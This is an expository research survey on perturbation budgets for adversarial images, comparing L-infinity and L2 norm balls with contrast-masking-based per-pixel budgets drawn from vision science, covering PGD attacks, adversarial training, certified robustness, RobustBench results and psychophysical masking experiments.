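# Perceptual Budgets for Adversarial Images: Contrast Masking Compared with L-infinity and L2 Norm Balls

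## Adversarial examples and norm-ball budgets

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the colour values of a photograph by a few levels each, in a pattern computed from the classifier. The classifier's output changes from "golden retriever" to "container ship", while a person still sees the same dog. Research on the effect in deep neural networks dates from 2013, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the number of papers on it above 3,000.

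A perturbation budget is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. Without one, an attacker could change a classifier's answer by simply replacing the image with a different one. Most work uses a norm ball, which caps the overall size of the change and treats every pixel alike. Masking-based budgets instead depend on the image, allowing larger changes where texture hides them and smaller ones in smooth areas such as sky or skin.

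### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A budget is one part of a threat model, the description of what an attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a defence's claims are often either unfalsifiable or refuted by any experiment.

Let C(x) be the label a classifier gives image x, y the true label and x′ the altered image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts an untargeted attack as successful if the classifier gives any wrong label, so that C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y\*, where y\* is a label the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

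Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges from white-box settings, where they have the model and all its parameters, to black-box settings, where they can only submit images and read the outputs. Most evaluations assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. This choice also follows an old principle from cryptography that nobody should count on keeping the design of a defence secret.

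Carlini and colleagues describe the usual way to define the permitted changes, which is to choose a distance D between images and a number ε (epsilon), then allow any image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original. The rationale is that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows. The size limit is a proxy for preserving the picture's content, and other fields do without one. In malware detection, for example, an attacker may rewrite any amount of the file as long as the program still does its damage.

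The permitted changes also determine what counts as breaking a defence. If its designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with a larger L2 change may reveal something useful about the defence, but it does not refute their claim.

### The L-infinity and L2 balls

Software stores each pixel of a colour image as three values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1 and one level is 1/255. Let the perturbation δ = x′ − x have one entry for each of the d values in the image. The two common balls are

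L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max over i of |δᵢ| ≤ ε

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²) ≤ ε

The L-infinity ball allows every pixel value to change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change, so the set of allowed images is a cube centred on the original. The L2 ball limits the Euclidean distance from the original, so an attacker can make small changes to many values or a large change to one.

RobustBench, a benchmark by Croce and colleagues, uses an L-infinity ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32×32 images in 10 and 100 classes. Its L-infinity ε for ImageNet is 4/255, and its L2 radius for the CIFAR images is 0.5.

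These balls became standard largely because they are easy to work with. If an attack step lands outside the ball, one line of arithmetic projects the image back into it. One number fixes the whole budget, so scores for two defences tested at 8/255 are comparable because both were tested against the same set of allowed changes. The symmetry of the balls also makes proofs tractable. Inertia played some part too. According to its early website, RobustBench started with norm balls because they were the best-studied case, and would add other perturbation sets later.

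Researchers in this literature do not claim that the balls describe human vision. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote that the allowed set of perturbations should capture perceptual similarity. They took the L-infinity ball as a natural first choice and left better notions to future research. Croce and colleagues justify the usual ε values on the grounds that the true class should stay the same within the ball. That is a weaker condition than invisibility. RBC Borealis, a bank's research institute, has shown that smooth, slowly varying perturbations can be plainly visible while staying within 16/255.

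Carlini and colleagues call the norm-ball threat model "highly limited" but defend it on the grounds that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. This argument works well if the realistic threat includes everything in the ball. A masking-based budget does not, because in smooth areas it may exclude changes that the L-infinity ball permits. A model could therefore in principle fail inside the ball but remain robust under the masking-based budget. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

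### Searching the ball, and training against the search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the workhorse attack. It repeatedly steps along the loss gradient and moves the result back inside the budget. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong a network with parameters θ is about image x with label y, and the gradient with respect to x gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change makes the network more wrong. For an L-infinity budget the attack goes as follows:

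1. Start from a random point in the ball around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. Clip it to the valid range from 0 to 1 as well.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is up.

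In symbols, with S for the allowed set of perturbations and Π for the projection,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π₍ₓ₊S₎ ( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For an L2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If ‖δ‖₂ then exceeds ε, the projection multiplies the whole perturbation δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. With either norm, the budget enters the iteration only through S, the set of allowed perturbations, so a different budget requires only a different projection and perhaps a better-scaled step.

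More steps make a stronger attack. On one CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, a single large step at ε = 8/255 reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven PGD steps reduced it to 50.0%, and twenty reduced it to 45.8%. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The experiments support this conjecture well, but PGD can still miss an isolated point with a higher loss.

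Adversarial training uses the attack as a source of training data. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so the trainer runs a few PGD steps on each batch and then updates the network on the attacked images. The CIFAR-10 network above was trained with seven steps of 2/255 each, within a total budget of 8/255. Danskin's theorem justifies this method of descent when the loss is smooth and the attack is exact. Neither condition holds here, but the training loss still falls steadily.

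Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Small networks did worse still, and some that were trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

The protection also depends on the budget used in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture at several values of ε and tested each model at all of them. The model trained at 1/255 scored 86.8% against attacks of that size and 20.5% at 8/255. The model trained at 8/255 scored 43.1% at 8/255, but its accuracy on clean images was nine points lower than the first model's. With few exceptions, the best model at each test budget was the one trained for it. These models differed only in the size of the ball used in training, so there is little reason to expect protection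 to carry over automatically to a budget of another shape.

### What a certificate states

When PGD fails to fool a model on an image, either no adversarial example exists in the ball or the attack was too weak to find one. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, so any one attack gives only an upper bound on it. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly for norm balls is NP-hard, even for single-layer networks.

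Certified robustness approaches the figure from below. A certificate is a proof, for one image and one model, that no perturbation in a given set changes the prediction. Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get one for large networks. Take any classifier f, add random Gaussian noise to the image many times over, and let the most frequent answer win. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives the definition of the smoothed classifier g:

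g(x) = the class k that maximises P( f(x + η) = k ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier g gives the same prediction everywhere within an L2 radius computed from the margin between the top class and the runner-up. The smoothing noise has the same strength σ at every pixel and in every direction, so the guaranteed region is a ball. They certified 49% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for L2 perturbations smaller than 0.5, when no other certified defence worked on ImageNet.

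A robustness certificate covers only the perturbations in its stated set. For example, a certificate for sizes up to 0.5 does not cover a perturbation of size 0.6, even one that no human could see.

### How RobustBench scores models

Most defences come without certificates, so RobustBench tests them with attacks that are meant to be strong and uniform. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and a black-box attack that uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly after all four.

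Croce and colleagues also restrict which models they accept. A defence can score well by depriving attacks of useful gradients while leaving the model just as fragile. This failure is called gradient masking and is unrelated to contrast masking in vision science. To guard against it, they exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop before producing an output.

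In April 2026, the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy, and an undefended network scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a different attack may lower it. For example, the runner-up, MeanSparse, which adds a sparsifying operation to an adversarially trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation. A verified model lower on the leaderboard has a provable accuracy of 32.24%, which is a lower bound close to its 32.64% under AutoAttack, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

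The best score on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard was 42.66%. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest of four leading models scored 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255 on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. They then generated images on which pairs of these models disagreed and showed them to 60 people. The people mostly agreed with one another, but each model matched their choices at about chance level. Stability inside a norm ball evidently does not make a model categorize images as people do.

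Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones and calculated what each had paid in clean accuracy.

| Budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean-accuracy gap to an ordinary model of matching architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
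| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The CIFAR gaps are rough because Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the reference for more than half of those models. None of the CIFAR-10 models in the comparison is newer than 2024. Progress on this budget may have stalled, or people may have stopped submitting.

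### One image under both budgets

A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet models, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, a number whose square root is about 388.

Under the L-infinity budget of 4/255, an attacker can change every value by up to four levels out of 255. If every value changes by the full amount, the perturbation has an L2 size of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1.

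An attacker with an L2 budget of 3 can spread it evenly over the picture, changing each value by 3/388, or about 2/255, which is half the L-infinity limit. The attacker can also concentrate the whole budget in a patch of 16×16 pixels, which has 768 values and covers about half a percent of the picture. Each value in the patch can then change by 3/√768, or about 28/255, seven times the L-infinity limit. At the extreme, the same budget allows the attacker to turn three pixels from pure black to pure white.

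Both formulas depend on δ and ε but not on the clean image x. In a clear sky, a patch whose pixels shift by 28 levels, alternating up and down, would appear as a speckled square. On a gravel path, the same patch may well pass unnoticed, because a pattern needs more contrast to be seen against a texture than against a plain surface. The L2 ball admits the patch in both places, and the L-infinity ball rejects it in both. Lowering ε enough to exclude the speckled sky also excludes changes to the gravel that nobody would notice, and raising it enough to allow those changes also allows the speckled sky. This raises the question of whether the bound should depend on the image.

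## How texture hides a pattern from the eye

Contrast masking is the rise in the contrast needed to see a pattern when it lies on another pattern, such as a texture. Compression and watermarking software has long relied on it to hide alterations, and *A Patch-Based Structural Masking Model with an Application to Compression* (Chandler, Gaubatz and Hemami, 2009) calls it perhaps the most commonly used property of human vision in image processing. Most of the basic measurements come from striped patterns on grey screens, and later work on photographs showed that masking is more complicated than those measurements suggested.

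### Contrast, spatial frequency and thresholds

The standard test pattern is a sine-wave grating, a row of soft-edged light and dark bars. Its luminance, the amount of light leaving the screen, varies with position x as

L(x) = L₀ (1 + C cos 2πfx)

Here L₀ is the mean luminance and f is the spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle. A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree. C is the contrast, (Lmax − Lmin)/(Lmax + Lmin), where Lmax and Lmin are the luminances of the brightest and darkest parts of the bars. It runs from 0 for a blank field to 100% when the dark bars are fully black. Photographs don't have such regular bars, so researchers measure their root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, the standard deviation of the luminance divided by its mean.

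A detection threshold is the contrast at which observers trying to detect a pattern give a fixed percentage of correct answers. If people are asked whether they see the pattern, their answers depend on how sure they need to be before saying yes, as well as on their eyesight. Forced choice avoids this by showing the observer two displays, only one of which contains the pattern, and asking which one it is. Guessing gives 50% correct. A common procedure lowers the contrast after three consecutive correct answers and raises it after one error. It settles at the contrast where the chance of three correct answers in a row is 50%. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then p³ = 0.5 and p is about 79%.

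Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of the threshold, and the contrast sensitivity function gives it for each spatial frequency. Watson and Solomon (1997), in *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, plot this function for small patches of grating. Sensitivity peaks at 62 near 1 cycle per degree, a threshold of about 1.6% contrast, and drops to roughly half its peak by 4 cycles per degree. Larger gratings are easier to see. Sensitivity also depends on light level. *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels* (2020) covers screens from 0.02 to 7,000 candelas per square metre and reports that sensitivity to light-dark patterns declines again above 200. A threshold therefore applies to a particular pattern, size, screen and viewing distance.

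### Legge and Foley's experiment

*Contrast masking in human vision* (Legge and Foley, 1980) reports the classic measurements of masking. Three practised observers looked for a vertical grating of 2 cycles per degree (the signal) on top of another vertical grating (the masker). Each trial had two exposures of 200 milliseconds. The masker appeared in both and the signal in only one, and the observer pressed a key to say which. The maskers had seven frequencies between 1 and 4 cycles per degree and eleven contrasts, doubling from 0.05% to 51.2%. The experiment ran twice, once with gratings 6 degrees wide and once with strips 0.75 degrees wide, which held only one and a half cycles of the signal.

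Without a masker, the three observers' thresholds were 0.28%, 0.28% and 0.31% for the wide gratings and close to 0.5% for the strips.

Strong maskers raised these thresholds in a regular way. For wide gratings and masker contrasts of 3.2% and up, the data for each masker frequency lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the lines were roughly parallel. Legge and Foley summarised them as

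C_t = [k(f) · C]^0.62

where C_t is the signal's threshold, C is the masker's contrast and k(f) measures how effectively a masker of frequency f hides this signal. The exponent is an average over fits that ranged from 0.53 to 0.71. Because it is below 1, masking grows more slowly than the masker: doubling the masker's contrast raises the threshold by about 54%. The strongest masker at the signal's own frequency brought the threshold to about 4.5%, some fifteen times its unmasked value.

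Masking weakened as the masker's frequency moved away from the signal's. According to the fitted values of k, a masker at 4 cycles per degree, an octave above the signal, raises the threshold about half as much as one at the signal's frequency. A masker an octave below raises it about a third as much. A texture therefore best hides patterns of a similar scale. Broad folds in a curtain, for example, do little to hide a fine-grained pattern.

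Very weak maskers instead made the signal easier to see, an effect called facilitation, or the pedestal effect. A masker of 0.4% contrast at the signal's own frequency lowered the threshold by a factor of about two and a half. For wide gratings, the benefit was largely gone once the two frequencies differed by half an octave. Facilitation occurred only at masker contrasts below about 1%, which is fainter than almost any visible texture, but any account of masking has to explain it.

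Observers saw wide gratings at lower contrasts than narrow ones when the masker was weak or absent, but width made little difference to the thresholds above a masker contrast of about 6.4%. If this holds for other patterns, spreading a perturbation over a larger area makes it easier to notice in a clear sky but hardly affects its visibility on a strong texture.

### Divisive gain control

Vision scientists usually explain these results with channels, groups of visual neurons that each respond to a limited range of frequencies and orientations. Wilson, McFarlane and Phillips (1983) found their own masking data consistent with just six classes of frequency channel in central vision, with ranges between 1.25 and 2.5 octaves wide. In the gain-control account, which Foley put forward for masking in 1994 and Watson and Solomon extended to arbitrary images, the activity of many channels divides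 the response of each one:

rᵢ = Eᵢ^p / ( b^q + Σⱼ wⱼ Eⱼ^q )

Eᵢ is the raw output of channel i, which is proportional to the contrast of the pattern the channel is tuned to. The sum in the denominator pools the outputs of other channels and of channel i itself, with weights wⱼ. The constant b sets the contrast at which the division starts to have a noticeable effect. The exponents p and q control how steeply the numerator and denominator grow, and p is slightly larger than q. An observer can tell two displays apart when the responses to them differ by more than a fixed amount.

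A single grating of contrast c is enough to show how the formula produces both the dip and the rise. The response then reduces to

r(c) = a · c^p / ( b^q + c^q )

with a as a scale factor. If c is the masker's contrast, the threshold is the increment Δc that changes r by the fixed amount, so a steeper curve means a lower threshold.

- When c is much smaller than b, the denominator is almost constant and r grows as c^p. With p above 2 the curve steepens as c increases, and a faint masker lifts the signal onto a steeper part of it. The threshold falls.
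- When c is much larger than b, the denominator grows too and r is proportional to c^(p−q). That curve flattens, its slope falls as c^(p−q−1), and the threshold rises as c^(1−p+q).

Legge and Foley used a curve of this form in 1980, with p = 2.4, q = 2 and b = 0.75% contrast. These values predict an exponent of 1 − 2.4 + 2 = 0.6 for strong maskers, and they measured 0.62. Applied to a single detector, their published constants give a threshold of about 0.4% on a blank field, 0.2% on a 0.4% masker, 1.2% on a 6.4% masker and 4.3% on a 51.2% masker.

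In 1980, however, they attributed the flattening to compression inside the channel that detects the signal. If so, a masker that barely excites this channel should hardly mask. Foley and Boynton tested this with a vertical target on gratings tilted by 0, 11.25, 22.5, 45 and 90 degrees. Masking weakened as the tilt increased but persisted even for strongly tilted gratings, which hardly excite the target's channel. The pool in the denominator explains this because it includes channels tuned to other orientations. Facilitation also persisted when they laid a tilted grating of fixed contrast over the display, as it should if that grating adds to the denominator but not to the numerator.

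Watson and Solomon fitted the model to 88 thresholds from each of two observers. The typical error was 1.7 decibels for one and 2.0 for the other (2 decibels is a factor of about 1.26). The observers differed from each other by 2.1 decibels, so the model's error for each was about as large as the difference between them. The best-fitting pool covered nearly all orientations but was narrow across the image, with a width of about 0.8 degrees for one observer and 0.3 degrees for the other at 2 cycles per degree. The experiments were not designed to measure this width, but other work also suggests that it is small, which would mean that a texture hides only the parts of a pattern that overlap it.

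Gain control probably explains only part of the masking. Random noise also hides a target by making the observer's internal evidence less reliable, and Watson and Solomon concede that this may account for some of the masking in their data.

### Masking in photographs

Photographs contain all scales and orientations at once. In *Local luminance and contrast in natural images*, Frazor and Geisler (2006) found that brightness and contrast also vary substantially from place to place within a single image. Only experiments can show whether laws derived from gratings also hold for photographs.

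Chandler and colleagues cut 14 patches of 64×64 pixels from photographs and sorted them by eye into textures (such as fur and a basket), edges (such as a sail and a post) and structures, which have some recognisable organisation but are neither textures nor edges. The distortion was a compression error centred on 4.6 cycles per degree. Four observers chose between a clean and a distorted copy while the experimenters varied the patch's contrast.

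On barely visible patches, the thresholds were similar across content types, at 0.8% to 0.9% RMS contrast. At the highest patch contrast, 64%, they varied greatly with the type of content.

| Patch | Threshold at 64% patch contrast | Best-fitting q, with p fixed at 2.4 | Prediction error with texture settings | Prediction error with the patch type's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 12.3% | 2.32 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
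| Structures | 7.5% | 1.94 | 0.213 | 0.176 |
| Edges | 2.9% | 1.72 | 0.485 | 0.215 |

The errors are root-mean-square differences between the logarithms of predicted and measured thresholds. A gain-control model with the usual settings worked well on textures but badly overestimated how much an edge can hide. Refitting the model to edges more than halved its error, but its predictions still correlated only weakly with the measurements, at 0.58. Chandler and colleagues conclude that one set of parameters is not enough and that software should classify a patch before estimating its masking. Measuring texture by local variation alone can therefore mislead, because a strong edge has plenty of variation but masks relatively little. However, the sample was small, and the people who sorted the patches already expected the outcome.

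Alam, Vilankar and colleagues (2014), in *Local masking in natural images*, covered whole scenes instead of selected patches. They divided 30 photographs into patches 1.9 degrees wide and measured the threshold for striped noise of 3.7 cycles per degree in each patch by having viewers choose among three displays. The thresholds form a map of how much distortion each part of a photograph can hide. Simple measurements of the patches predicted the thresholds poorly. Sharpness had a correlation of 0.7 with them, and no other low-level feature they tested exceeded 0.52. A gain-control model reached 0.79 on average.

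The dissertation *Visual masking in natural scenes* tuned the model further and raised its correlation on the same maps to 0.83. The remaining error of 5.2 decibels corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in contrast, so a bound taken directly from the model would often be too generous or too strict by about that factor. Patches with recognisable content needed a separate correction, which raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.77 in a photograph of geckos.

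In all of these experiments, observers could compare an image with an altered copy of itself. People can seldom do that outside a laboratory, and someone shown an adversarial image does not normally have the original. Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017), in *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, therefore used a task without this comparison. Three observers saw one patch of a photograph at a time for a quarter of a second, never the same patch twice, and said whether it contained a target, which was a small grating or plaid of 4 cycles per degree. The researchers had cut millions of patches from 1,204 photographs and sorted them into 1,000 bins by luminance, contrast and similarity to the target, meaning how far a patch shared the target's frequencies and orientations.

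The target amplitude needed for 69% correct answers rose roughly in a straight line along each of the three dimensions. A formula that multiplies them captures the pattern:

threshold ∝ (L + k_L)(C + k_C)(S + k_S)

L, C and S are the background's luminance, contrast and similarity, and the k terms are small constants. Sebastian and colleagues derived the formula from the photographs themselves, using a simple detector that multiplies the image by a template of the target and sums the result. They calculated how much the detector's output varies across the backgrounds in each bin when no target is present. The more it varies, the stronger a target must be to stand out. The thresholds calculated from this variation correlated with human thresholds at 0.98, although people needed nearly three times the amplitude throughout.

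The linear rise in threshold with contrast differs from the power law with exponent 0.62 that Legge and Foley found. If texture contrast increases tenfold, the threshold rises about fourfold under the power law and about tenfold under the proportional rule. Chandler and colleagues' fits suggest that the material explains part of this difference. With their values of q, the exponent 1 − p + q is 0.92 for textures and 0.32 for edges. The tasks also differ, since a masker that stays the same in both displays of a trial adds less uncertainty than a new background every time. For a viewer who has never seen the clean image, the proportional rule is probably the better guide on textures.

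Two patches with equal luminance, contrast and similarity to a target can still differ in how well they hide it. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, found that a target was easiest to see when its light and dark bars lined up with those in the background, and hardest when light fell on dark and dark on light. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* (2022) had reported the same asymmetry for targets placed on contours in a search task. A change that weakens an existing contour may therefore be harder to notice than an equally large one that strengthens it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to observers' slight uncertainty about where the target lies. When they added a few minutes of arc of this uncertainty to the template detector, it showed the same asymmetry as human observers.

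All of this concerns light and dark, but an attacker can also change colours. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* reports that thresholds for distortions in two colour channels also tended to be higher in patches with more variance, entropy or edges.

### One grey level on a screen

We can compare these thresholds directly with the budgets for adversarial images. On a typical screen, a stored value v produces a luminance roughly proportional to (v/255)^2.2, where 2.2 is the display's gamma. Near the mid-grey value of 128, a change of one level shifts the luminance by 2.2/128, or about 1.7%. Stripes that alternate between one level above mid-grey and one level below therefore have a contrast of about 1.7%. Real screens differ a little, and the curve Chandler and colleagues measured for their monitor gives about 1.5%.

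Their observers sat where one degree of visual angle covered 36.8 pixels. At that distance a 224×224 image is about 6 degrees wide, the same as Legge and Foley's wide gratings, and a grating of 2 cycles per degree has bars about nine pixels wide. If such bars alternately raise and lower the pixels of a smooth grey image by one level, a quarter of the 4/255 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet, their contrast is about 1.7%. That is nearly six times the best-case threshold of 0.3%, so an attentive observer should see them easily. A small patch of grating with the same contrast would be only just above its threshold, which is about 1.6% at the best frequency. At the full 4/255 the contrast would be about 6.9%, above even the 4.5% threshold under Legge and Foley's strongest masker.

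Perturbations that change from pixel to pixel are much finer than this. At the same distance, a pattern that alternates with every pixel has 18.4 cycles per degree. Chandler and colleagues gave their model a sensitivity of 0.631 for the band around 4.6 cycles per degree and 0.068 for the finest band, two octaves higher, so the finest patterns need about nine times the contrast to be visible. If a contrast of 0.8% is enough in the coarser band on a nearly plain patch, the finest band needs roughly 7.5%. Alternating by one level gives a contrast of 1.7%, far below this threshold, and alternating by four levels comes close to it.

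Another reason random noise is harder to see than coarse stripes of the same amplitude is that its energy is spread over all frequencies and orientations. If every pixel moves up or down by one level at random, only about 1/64 of the energy falls in the band of vertical patterns that Chandler and colleagues tested. The RMS contrast in that band is therefore 1.7% divided by 8 (the square root of 64), or about 0.2%, which is a quarter of the threshold. Noise of four levels has a contrast of about 0.9% in the same band, which is just about enough to see. These are rough estimates for a plain grey field, and they probably understate visibility because the eye can combine weak evidence from several bands.

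Detection thresholds also depend on viewing distance. At half the distance, or twice the magnification, the pixel-by-pixel pattern drops to 9.2 cycles per degree, where the same model predicts about four times the sensitivity. The threshold falls to about 2%, so a four-level alternation that was barely detectable now has more than three times the threshold contrast.

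## Turning masking into a per-pixel budget

A masking-based budget replaces the single limit ε with a separate limit for each pixel. Its general form is

|δᵢ| ≤ κ · mᵢ(x) for every i

The number mᵢ(x) is computed from the clean image x around pixel i, and is large in busy texture and small in smooth areas. The map of these numbers determines how the tolerance varies across the image, and the factor κ (kappa) scales the whole map to set the overall tolerance. If every mᵢ is 1 and κ equals ε, the result is the ordinary L-infinity ball. The published maps have shapes based on vision science, but their designers have mostly set κ by trial and error.

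### Boxes and ellipsoids

Suppose an image had only two pixels, one in the sky with a limit of 1 level and one on gravel with a limit of 8. The allowed perturbations would form a rectangle 2 levels wide and 16 high, whereas an L-infinity budget would give a square. A real image has d values, so its budget is a d-dimensional box with sides of length 2κmᵢ.

The weighted L2 version is

Σ (δᵢ/mᵢ)² ≤ κ²

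This is an ellipsoid that reaches κmᵢ along axis i. The box allows every value to reach its limit at once, but the ellipsoid allows a value to reach its limit only if all the others stay unchanged. If N values share the ellipsoid's budget evenly, each can change by up to 1/√N of its limit.

Let zᵢ = δᵢ/mᵢ, the change at each pixel as a multiple of its local tolerance. In these units, the box becomes |zᵢ| ≤ κ, an ordinary L-infinity ball of radius κ, and the ellipsoid becomes an ordinary L2 ball. The altered image is x′ᵢ = xᵢ + mᵢzᵢ.

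Existing attacks therefore need very little modification. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to zᵢ is mᵢ times the gradient with respect to δᵢ. Since mᵢ is positive, the two have the same sign, and a sign step of size α in z moves pixel i by αmᵢ. PGD on the box differs from ordinary PGD only in that the step at each pixel is proportional to mᵢ and the projection clips each value to the range from max(0, xᵢ − κmᵢ) to min(1, xᵢ + κmᵢ). The attacker leaves out pixels where mᵢ is 0, because the division fails there and those pixels cannot change anyway.

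*Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses this scaled sign step. The method in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) multiplies a map of this kind by tanh(z), which always lies between −1 and 1, so it needs no projection.

Unequal limits also have uses unrelated to human vision. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, searched for the largest box around an input in which a network's prediction provably stays the same, and found that boxes with unequal sides had larger volumes than uniform ones. *ANCER* (2021) does something similar with ellipsoids, and *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) certifies spam detectors against unequal changes to their input features. The shapes in the first two works are longest in the directions where the classifier's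 prediction is most stable. A masking map is instead based on what a human viewer would notice, so it may allow large changes to a pixel to which the classifier is very sensitive.

### Luo and colleagues' distance

The simplest measure of local texture is the standard deviation (SD) of the values of a pixel and its eight neighbours. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, cite Legge and Foley's masking experiments and define the sensitivity of a pixel as the reciprocal of this number:

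Sen(xᵢ) = 1/SD(xᵢ)

They then multiply the size of each change by the pixel's sensitivity and add up the results:

D(x′, x) = Σ |δᵢ| · Sen(xᵢ) ≤ D_max

The implied tolerance is mᵢ = SD(xᵢ), but the budget limits only the weighted sum of the changes, so an attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels. For CIFAR-10, with values between 0 and 1, Luo and colleagues set the budget, D_max, to 70 because they judged that smaller distances would not attract much attention. An attacker can then change 100 pixels by 0.07 each, or 18 levels out of 255, if the SD around them is 0.1, but by less than 2 levels each if the SD is 0.01. If the attacker changes only one pixel, and its SD is 0.1, the formula allows a change of 7. That is seven times the range from black to white, so the budget does not limit that pixel at all.

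Their attack repeatedly picks the pixels with the highest ratio of gradient to sensitivity. Sensitivity is 1/SD, so this ratio equals the gradient times SD, which is the gradient in the rescaled units above. The chosen pixels therefore tend to affect the classifier strongly and have busy surroundings.

As evidence that the distance tracks human vision, Luo and colleagues report that it averages 52.0 for their own adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 92.3 for those of a rival attack, which looked worst to them. However, their attack uses this distance to choose which pixels to change, so its low score is weak evidence.

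A bigger problem is that SD does not distinguish textures from edges. If a pixel of 0.5 lies on a soft vertical edge, with a column of 0.1 on its left and a column of 0.9 on its right, the SD is about 0.33. That is higher than in most textures, so the pixel gets a very large tolerance. But in Chandler and colleagues' measurements, edges hid only about a quarter as much distortion as textures of the same contrast.

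In *GreedyFool*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) object that the distance also ignores the brightness of the background and the eye's unequal sensitivity to different colours. They keep the division by SD but count each change in steps that depend on brightness. They also weight red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114, so a change in green counts about five times as much as the same change in blue.

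### The sigma-map

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to rule out changes along edges as well as in flat areas. For each pixel they compute two standard deviations, one from the pixel and its two neighbours in the row and one from the pixel and its two neighbours in the column. The sigma-map takes the smaller of the two and then its square root:

σᵢ = √( min{ σᵢ(row), σᵢ(column) } )

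For greyscale images, the limit is |δᵢ| ≤ κσᵢ. Croce and Hein use κ = 0.8 for MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

Take a pixel of 0.50 with neighbours of 0.40 and 0.60 in its row and 0.45 and 0.55 in its column.

- Row: the values 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of √(0.02/3), or 0.082.
- Column: the values 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 have a standard deviation of √(0.005/3), or 0.041.
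- The smaller is 0.041, and its square root is about 0.20.
- The limit is 0.8 × 0.20, or about 0.16, so the pixel may take any value from 0.34 to 0.66.

On a straight vertical edge, the same pixel could have neighbours of 0.10 and 0.90 in its row, and 0.50 both above and below it. The standard deviation is then 0.33 along the row and 0 along the column. σᵢ is the smaller of the two, so the budget allows no change to the pixel.

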